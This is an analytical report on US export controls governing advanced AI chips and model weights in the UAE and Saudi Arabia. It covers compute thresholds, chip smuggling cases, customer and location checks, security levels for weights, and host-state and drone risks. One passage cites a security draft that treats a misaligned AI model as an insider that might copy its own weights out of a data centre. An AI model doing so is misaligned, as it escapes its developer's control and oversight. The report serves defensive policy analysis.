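The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It also wanted to limit their use of such chips to run models. But the control depends on the customer's corporate nationality and the amount of computing power, not on what the model can do. It applies to a Chinese bank that rents 800 H100s to detect fraud. An Emirati company that uses 50,000 of its own chips to train a model that could help an amateur build a weapon falls under the control only if it trains the model for a covered company.

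The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale questioned whether BIS can regulate the renting of computing power under its existing statute, since BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority. Congress did not pass the bill. BIS also maintains that a 2023 control already required a licence when a covered company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the amount. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable.

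### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP when it provides covered companies with 758 H100s.

The GB300 systems now going to the Gulf contain a newer processor, the B300. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the B300's TPP at about 54,000, which means it would take 223 chips to exceed the threshold. The article describes its conversions as rough, and BIS has not published its own.

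| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is small compared with the Gulf's purchases. If each of the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 counts as one B300 chip, the threshold is less than 1 percent of that order. In the earlier example, the Singapore company could rent 200 B300s (10.8 million TPP) without triggering the control, but not 300 (16.2 million TPP).

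The threshold is also low compared with what a developer needs to train a frontier model. Twelve million TPP equals 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second at peak speed. A training run at 40 percent of that speed would take just over five years to complete 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit could not realistically train such a model there.

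Running a finished model is much easier, since even a very large one can run on a few eight-chip servers, and 758 H100s would fill about 95. A company could also rent 700 H100s at each of several separate sites. BIS adds sites together only if they are "linked", meaning a network lets them share work as one system. Training a single model across the sites would normally require such a link, but answering users' questions would not. The control therefore fits BIS's aim of hindering training better than its aim of limiting use.

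### How the rules apply in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, which the UAE left in July. Sending advanced chips to Saudi Arabia has required a licence since 2023, and still does under the November rule. No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The July exemptions apply only to recipients in the UAE, so they do not help Humain, and G42 would need permission to send spare chips from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh.

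The same difference applies to American companies. xAI can import chips into the UAE without a licence, but the chips for its planned Saudi data centre require one. In November BIS also introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said posed a higher risk of diversion. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States if their suppliers file monthly reports, but did not extend that exemption to Saudi Arabia. An American company may therefore find it easier to get chips into Malaysia than into Saudi Arabia.

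The same control on renting out computing power applies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. If Humain provides covered companies with more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence for that use in addition to any licence under which the chips entered Saudi Arabia. The control exempts neither approved entities in the UAE nor foreign data centres run by American companies, so Microsoft must observe the limit in Abu Dhabi too.

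BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. The UAE has more to lose from a downgrade than Saudi Arabia. BIS has a more direct means of control in Saudi Arabia, because it can attach conditions to every new licence for Humain.

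## How is diversion to China checked in the Gulf?

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies that run Gulf data centres do most of the checking for diversion themselves. G42 keeps American chips in a controlled environment that the US State Department says is operational. It has also announced a stronger system that would show US officials where the chips are and who is using them. BIS can also send inspectors. These checks have to cover the possibility of a Chinese company acquiring the chips, renting their computing power, or learning from the people who work with them.

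### Shipping chips onward

If a company in Abu Dhabi secretly sold a rack of 72 chips to a broker in Hong Kong, an inspector with the supplier's list of serial numbers could visit the data centre, count the racks and find one missing. David Sacks's argument about two-ton server racks relies on this kind of check. The Gulf also has few enough racks to count. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 486 such racks, which a small team could count in a day. Even the 500,000 chips a year in the draft UAE deal would fill only about 7,000 racks.

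But inspectors also have to know that the racks are real. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a broker and two employees of a server maker with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection after the real servers had gone. The manufacturer audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. No court has tested these allegations.

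Fake hardware would be harder to pass off as real in a working data centre than in a warehouse full of boxes. Real chips draw power, and an inspector can read a rack's serial numbers electronically and run a test calculation on it. So Sacks's argument is good for installed racks, provided that inspectors arrive at short notice and switch them on. It is weaker for chips in transit or storage.

Paper records can help check for diversion. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* reported that in another US case, a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million named a customer in Singapore, but US export control officers visited the address and found no such company. By then, the chips had apparently already gone elsewhere.

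Location verification would save inspectors some travel. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen to a server in Abu Dhabi, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, but he can unplug the chip, so an operator would have to explain every chip that stops responding. The method fails if he can extract the secret key that the chip uses to produce its codes and put it in another machine in Abu Dhabi.

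### How much smuggling is there, and does any of it pass through the Gulf?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions, discounted them for errors and for chips that may never have reached China, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese black-market sellers by each seller's likely sales. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

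The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that 25 percent is detected. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions. One is the server case above, whose manufacturer Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only 86,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips had gone to China.

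The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier given a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, which it described as an extrapolation from known cases (CNAS, 2025). The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for estimating the black market.

The best-documented routes run through Southeast Asia. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, but Kondi counted only chips that the records named explicitly. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

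Epoch AI's list of cases includes no Gulf route. A source's claim to Reuters in early 2025 about smugglers in the UAE is weak evidence of smuggling through the Gulf, but there is also little evidence against such smuggling. Kondi searched Southeast Asian trade data, which would not show a shipment from Dubai to Hong Kong. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, before most of the newly approved chips reached the Gulf. Comparing Emirati export records with Chinese import records would be an easy next step, although it would miss servers that smugglers had mislabelled.

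BIS has limited means to investigate. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but its assistant secretary for enforcement argued for more money and staff at a House hearing in February 2026, according to Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chaired the hearing, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026).

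### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

A company in Shanghai can use chips in Abu Dhabi over a network without moving them. An inspector would still count the right number of chips, and location checks would correctly place each one there. This is the main weakness in Sacks's argument, so data centres have to check their customers as well as their hardware.

Suppose a start-up registered in Dubai asks G42 for 2,000 B300 chips. G42 first confirms that the company exists and identifies its directors. It then traces the shareholders to the ultimate parent, because BIS's November rule places restrictions on large rentals to companies with a parent headquartered in China. G42 should also check who pays, because a start-up with a respectable Emirati director may still pay its bills from a bank account in Shanghai.

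If a front company passes these checks, usage logs may still expose it, because they can record who signed in, from where, and how many chips they used for how long. A Dubai start-up whose engineers all connect from Shanghai would warrant an inquiry. But engineers can disguise their location, and the start-up might do all the work in Dubai before sending the finished model to a Chinese client. G42 would struggle to detect that without seeing the start-up's contracts.

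A company's ownership can remain unclear even after years of scrutiny. Bloomberg and the New York Times had reported that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and US officials were already looking into it, but Kondi concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. A sales team in Abu Dhabi, which has less time and earns a commission on sales, is unlikely to find out more about who owns a buyer.

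The smuggling estimates don't measure this route because Epoch AI left out Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, which it described in April 2026 as generally permitted under US rules. Before November, then, a Chinese customer often had no reason to hide this use and prosecutors had no crime to charge. A lack of court cases from that period is weak evidence of how much Gulf computing power Chinese companies used.

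### Passing on know-how

An engineer who leaves G42 for Huawei could explain how to connect thousands of chips into a cluster or keep a long training run from failing. A business partner could pass on designs or research. US intelligence believed that China was trying to use its relationship with G42 to obtain American technology and AI research, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. G42 is also alleged to have passed technology to Huawei in 2022, a disputed claim that doesn't depend on any chips changing hands.

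Staff screening is the first defence. G42 can look into an applicant's past employers, business interests and debts before allowing access to sensitive systems. Access controls then limit which files an engineer can open, and logs may show that he downloaded hundreds of designs in the week before he resigned, though they can't show what he remembers. Partners need similar checks on who owns them and what they receive. People can still get around all of these checks by sharing information when they meet a friend.

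Intelligence agencies seem to have found some of the problems that company checks missed. In 2023 the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess Sheikh Tahnoon, NDTV reported. When US intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, Gannon quietly hinted at them so that Emirati officials could act. It is a good sign that the officials responded, but it doesn't show that G42's own controls would have found the problems.

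### What G42 has built and what it has announced

G42 puts regulated American chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. In its February 2026 announcement, G42 listed controls on physical and network access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the regulated systems. It said the controls were in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. That does not mean an assessor has tested the environment and passed it. NDTV reported that Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks, but did not say who would carry them out.

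The environment appears to be running, since the State Department called it "already operational" in a statement about talks held in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. G42 had said the environment would govern the chips approved in November 2025, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. A G42 spokesperson called the company's security frameworks "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse" in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, but outsiders cannot yet verify that they prevent either.

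In the February announcement, G42 stated its "intent to develop" a further layer, an "assurance compute framework". The framework's main element would be a common operating picture, a continuous view of where the regulated chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to track the use of computing power cryptographically.

| Part of the system | Purpose | Public status |
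|---|---|---|
| Regulated Technology Environment | Control access, screen staff, log activity and separate regulated chips | Operational, according to the State Department |
| Common operating picture | Show the location, control and authorised use of chips | G42 and its US partners were still exploring it in March 2026 |
| Cryptographic tracking | Record how customers use computing power | G42 announced its intention in February 2026 |
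| End-user verification | Establish who is using the chips | Part of a voluntary pilot, according to a US official |

Cryptographic tracking usually relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes its hash. If each entry in a log also contains the hash of the previous entry, rewriting an old entry breaks the chain, so the change can be detected. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the speaker presented such a tool and said it could verify what data and code a job used, where it ran and who ran it, without showing the information to an auditor. The log protects entries from later changes, but it would also preserve a false name that a customer gave at the start. G42 promised "token-level tracking" without saying whether "token" meant a fragment of text that a model processes or a digital credential.

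Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the day after G42 announced it. He called it a pilot "on a voluntary basis" for cryptographic tracking and end-user verification, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was improperly using the clusters that G42 owns and uses. G42 is more cautious in its own text, promising "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed to BIS to a quarterly meeting.

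When a Democratic congresswoman asked Helberg about G42's former ties to China, he said they had ended "to the best of his knowledge", after "very thorough due diligence", according to *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He also said the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps" when the United States raised concerns. Helberg is well placed to know about the diligence, but he was defending a sale his administration wanted to make and describing a system G42 had not yet built.

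At the time, G42 still needed licences for its chips, so BIS could make the pilot a condition of the next shipment. In July BIS exempted the company without requiring the pilot. Two House Democrats, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded the department that the country no longer posed a diversion risk. They also requested the text of any agreements between the two governments and set a deadline of 2 September.

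BIS can still use Humain's licences to require the company to count chips, identify customers or admit inspectors. The undisclosed conditions of November 2025 may already include such requirements.

### Would Congress require chips to report their location?

The Chip Security Act would require a check on chips after export whether or not the buyer needed a licence, which would matter in the UAE because G42 can now import chips without one. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed periodic on-site audits, certification by an American company with continuous control of the chips, the location signals described above, or another method that the Commerce Department approved. Under that draft, Microsoft could presumably certify its own chips in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not while its headquarters are there.

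The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill called for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. This is a good point, since the men in the server case allegedly prepared their dummies before inspectors arrived. Rehman also criticised the deadline, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

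The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

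At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If Nvidia counts Core42 and Humain as neoclouds, the software could be tracking their chips before any law requires it.

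The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act. The House's version had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Eastland then reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final text, though both chambers still had to vote. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act alone would not restrict such use.

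### Could these checks reveal a dangerous training run or stolen weights?

Usage logs could reveal a very large training run. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 could complete 10^26 operations in about 33 days, working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed. The logs would show tens of thousands of chips working together for that long, probably for one customer, but not whether the resulting model could help somebody make a weapon. A smaller model trained on biological data might be more dangerous, and its training might look like an ordinary job.

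Logs would be useful against this danger only if a rule required operators to report runs above a set size to a specified body. Developers would also have to say what they were training and test it, and somebody would need the power to stop them. Hashes could then help confirm that the model a developer released was the one it had tested.

Counting racks and checking chips' locations would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy a model without moving any hardware. Customer checks would help only if the thief had posed as a customer. The monitoring, logging and staff screening in G42's environment are more promising. To catch a theft, the logs would have to cover every attempt to read or copy the weights and every large transfer out of the building, and someone would have to watch them closely enough to cut the connection. Staff screening would have to cover debts,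 as well as bribes from anyone, including people with no connection to China.

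## Do the conditions protect model weights against all attackers?

The published US conditions do not protect model weights against all attackers. They protect most against people and companies linked to China or other countries in Country Group D:5. They offer little protection against criminals and insiders without such links, and they would not stop the host state. Secret licence terms may go further, and the companies that run the data centres have their own reasons to guard valuable models.

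### How running a model exposes its weights

To serve Emirati customers from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would send an encrypted copy of a model's weights to a data centre there. When a server starts up, it fetches a key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips, where they stay while the model answers questions. A thief could steal the stored copy along with the key, read the chips' memory, or find a forgotten backup. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) listed 38 methods of attack, based on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

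Encryption protects the weights on the way to Abu Dhabi and on disk, but it is less useful against someone with physical access to the machine. RAND points out that such a person can install a device that records the key when a legitimate user enters it. A USB cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely costs about $180.

Operators can require staff to use software that lets them work with a model but not copy it. They can also limit how fast data leaves each server. Suppose a one-terabyte model runs on 100 servers, and each server sends text to 100 customers at 400 bytes a second per customer. Each server needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second, and copying the model at that rate would take about 290 days. But a thief who controlled all 100 servers could copy a different part from each and finish in under three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such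 limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and too disruptive.

Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. The hardware isolates its memory from the rest of the machine, even from the administrator, and produces a signed report of the software it is running. OpenAI could keep the decryption key in the United States and release it only to servers whose reports show approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for weight security, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

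It still has a gap that matters in the Gulf. The chips approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. Whoever controls the building can take a server to a laboratory and try such an attack.

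Operators can also divide duties among staff. G42's technicians might replace fans and power supplies while only Microsoft's engineers hold the credentials for the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let nobody work alone in the most sensitive areas. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Cleaners and air-conditioning engineers also count as having access, since anyone who can enter the room can plug in a device.

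Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned AI model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights out of the building. They expect many of the defences against foreign spies to hinder such a model too, but their draft includes no measures specifically for this danger.

### Whose weights are in the Gulf?

The best evidence that frontier weights are in the Gulf is Microsoft's November 2025 statement that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. But those models could be cheap older ones rather than the developers' best. A list of the models a cloud company offers in a country is weaker evidence than a statement about where the chips are, because the company can forward customers' questions to servers in another country.

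G42 is building the Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, which will presumably bring more weights there once the cluster opens. OpenAI could run finished models there, adapt them for local customers or train new ones. Training would expose more, because unfinished weights and the researchers' methods would also be on site. xAI could also place its models in the 500-megawatt data centre that Humain is planning for it in Saudi Arabia. It is not clear from the construction plans which models either company will send.

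Anthropic's position is more awkward. It supported the AI Diffusion Rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security, and it is not among the eight American companies that the July 2026 rule exempts from chip licensing in the UAE. Yet if Microsoft's description is accurate, Anthropic's weights are in the UAE on another company's chips. A developer that opposes sending chips to a country can therefore still have its models run there, unless its contracts with cloud companies prevent it. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know which models a developer allows abroad and what security it requires first.

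### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system could probably withstand.

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
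| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, interfaces that resist copying, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

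In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The upper levels are also less certain than the table suggests, because RAND's experts disagreed about them. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct the most capable states.

The level that the leading developers have reached is "not publicly stated anywhere", according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice that would fall short even of SL2. RAND's experts believed in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures for the lower levels.

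A newer draft by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026, suggests that SL5 is still some way off. They wrote it for a task force that wants frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The contributors they thanked include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors did not necessarily endorse the whole draft. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and redesigned chips. A Gulf campus built without them may be very expensive to upgrade.

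Their design keeps the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, for the developer's own use, but a model that answers questions from customers in Abu Dhabi needs a connection. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. So Chinese or Russian hackers could threaten a commercial model in Texas as well as one in the Gulf. Hosting the model in the Gulf adds risks from a different host state, a different workforce and a nearby war.

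The known conditions do not set a security level. The rescinded Diffusion Rule came closest, because it required dedicated devices and an insider-threat programme, which match parts of SL3. Holland & Knight confirms that BIS's November 2026 rule also abolished the data-centre approval programme that included those requirements.

*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposed a more modest standard for large data centres that run advanced models. Operators would follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely and match the security that US contractors need for unclassified government data. RAND includes the contractor standard in SL3, so the proposal would have been a reasonable defence against criminals but a doubtful one against a leading intelligence agency.

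G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment is in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft. But the catalogue's controls vary widely in strength, and Thiergart and colleagues had to add others to reach SL5. G42's statement could therefore mean anything from ordinary good practice to a very strong defence.

Even perfect security for model weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to techniques for improving models, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. This is another reason to be more cautious about training frontier models in the Gulf than about running finished ones there.

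### Which attackers do the conditions cover?

The table rates how much the known terms would hinder each attacker trying to steal weights from a Gulf data centre. "Undisclosed" means no reported term covers the attacker, but the secret text might.

| Attacker | Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft's UAE licence, 2024 | G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
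|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence | Partly covered | Partly covered | Undisclosed | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Other states | Partly covered | Partly covered, if in D:5 | Undisclosed | Not covered | Partly covered, if in D:5 |
| Criminals | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Insiders | Undisclosed | Partly covered | Undisclosed | Not covered | Not covered |
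| Host state | Undisclosed, but the state is not a party | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Physical assault | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Source | Reuters, Microsoft | Axios | Pietsch | Federal Register | The National Law Review |

The Chinese row looks best, but none of its terms fully protects against Chinese intelligence. The Huawei ban blocks one route of attack, and Microsoft's licence bars people with certain employers or nationalities. The November rule makes suppliers ask who owns a data centre's customers. That can help protect weights, because a customer may be able to spy on other users of the same chips. RAND cites a flaw revealed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. But a hacker in Shanghai could break in through an unpatched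 server without being a customer or an employee.

The conditions cover other states even more narrowly. The agreement reportedly bars G42 from sharing Microsoft's technology with other governments without US permission, but that doesn't stop a government from stealing it. The licence and the November rule screen for D:5 countries such as Russia and Iran, so a spy from a country outside that group would pass the screening.

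The biggest gap that the US government could easily fill is protection against criminals and insiders. An engineer in debt may sell access to anyone, and RAND warns that the buyer need not reveal who he is. A Russian agent could pose as an activist for openness at AI companies to recruit an idealist who would never knowingly help Russia. Nationality checks don't catch such people, but supervision, limits on copying and a well-run insider-threat programme might. These measures would also work against people recruited by China.

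G42's framework would improve several of these ratings if it works as described, but the July rule does not require it. The Saudi deals have not produced an equivalent description of Humain's defences, though Humain's licences could require such defences.

A physical assault might come from robbers or from an army. RAND mentions a Chicago data centre where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Guards and alarms are a reasonable defence against robbers but offer little protection against soldiers, especially those of the host state.

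### What could the host state do?

The host state is the hardest attacker to keep out because it controls the police, the border and the power supply around the data centre. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal weights secretly from outside. It warned that companies would find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power to carry out such thefts at home.

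An Emirati official who wanted a copy of the model weights could try to get one without a raid. He could appeal to a G42 engineer's patriotism, threaten a foreign technician with jail, or have border officers search a laptop at the airport, all of which RAND lists among the methods states can use. He could also put an intelligence officer on the maintenance crew.

The state could also use open force. RAND reports that on the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. If soldiers did the same in the UAE, staff could not wait for a court to decide whether Emirati law authorised the seizure.

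The state may not need to compel anybody at G42, because Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, is also the company's chairman and could give orders in that role. G42 is also building the Abu Dhabi campus, so its managers will probably know where the doors, cables and cameras are, even in halls that an American company operates. They would still have to defeat the American company's security to get at weights in those halls.

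According to RAND, someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. Emirati government agencies no longer need a licence for advanced chips, so computing power would not be an obstacle for them. BIS said in the Federal Register that the July rule would help "trusted entities in the UAE" gain secure access to sensitive goods. BIS thus treated the Emirati government as a safe recipient and did not provide for the possibility that it might steal weights.

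If the UAE government held a stolen copy of the weights, others could also steal it from there. The government's systems might be easier to break into than Microsoft's, and some have had Chinese suppliers. Lawfare reported in 2025 that the UAE's TAMM platform for government services relied on cloud services from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

There are good reasons to think the UAE would never try any of this. It depends on the United States for chips, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say need replacing every three to five years. If Washington stopped supplying them, a seized data centre would steadily lose its value. They also argue that nationalising data centres and combining their chips would not be straightforward. American engineers would notice soldiers in the building, and if the engineers kept the keys abroad, they could refuse to release them again. The UAE would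 also risk its defence partnership with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investments there. In peacetime, it can pay to use most of the models it might steal.

These arguments are persuasive about open seizure but weaker about secret copying, because the United States can punish only a theft that it detects and traces to the UAE. RAND notes that the most capable hacking groups usually stay hidden for years. A chip cutoff would also take effect slowly, while a copied model is useful at once. Gulf states' incentives could also change. Just Security suggested that they might want more control over the chips if AI became strategically important enough, and the same reasoning applies to the models. A government that feared for its survival in a war might accept heavy penalties to obtain a model that could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

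The problem is similar in Saudi Arabia because the state's wealth fund backs Humain. But Saudi agencies and companies still need licences for advanced chips, so BIS can set new terms before each shipment, whereas the Emirati government's exemption has no expiry date.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the host government to back security promises with legal guarantees and strong verification. Another proposal is the "data embassy", which would place data in a foreign data centre under US jurisdiction. According to Just Security, it was unclear in 2025 whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it. A data embassy would help most if an Emirati court or ministry demanded weights through legal channels. It could not stop a secret service willing to break the agreement, so a developer facing that threat would have to rely on technical defences or keep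 its most dangerous models out of the country.

### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The attacks disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that they forced all three sites offline and caused outages in banking and payments.

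The strikes damaged structures, interrupted power and took down two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

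The attacks on Amazon seem to have continued. The company reported another disruption in Bahrain after drone activity in late March, and there were reports of a further strike there around 1 April, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Amazon did not immediately comment on the later reports. The day before those reports, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies in the region, naming Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta.

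It is not known whether any frontier model's weights were in the damaged buildings. The article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon has data centres in many countries. The military did not say whether the strikes affected its operations.

If a drone destroys a server, the developer will still have other copies of the weights. The greater danger is theft afterwards, when rescue crews and contractors enter the building, disks go missing, and engineers desperate to restore service may connect equipment that the rules normally forbid. RAND describes attackers who deliberately disrupt an important service to provoke such shortcuts. Amazon also helped customers in Bahrain move to other regions. A developer that moved a model in the same hurry could leave a forgotten copy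 in a less secure place. An operator can prepare by setting keys to be destroyed automatically when a site loses power and by choosing a secure fallback site in advance.

No published US condition requires such preparation, and the strikes do not appear to have changed that. Four months after the strikes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the conditions for the UAE, partly as a reward for its help in the war. The November rule had a different purpose, which BIS described as keeping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. BIS may have added wartime requirements to individual licences without announcing them. Its closest public step towards protecting Gulf data centres was to make it easier for the eight exempt American companies to import security equipment such as thermal cameras, which may help guards spot intruders at night but will not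 stop drones.

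## Do the conditions limit dangerous uses or dangerous models?

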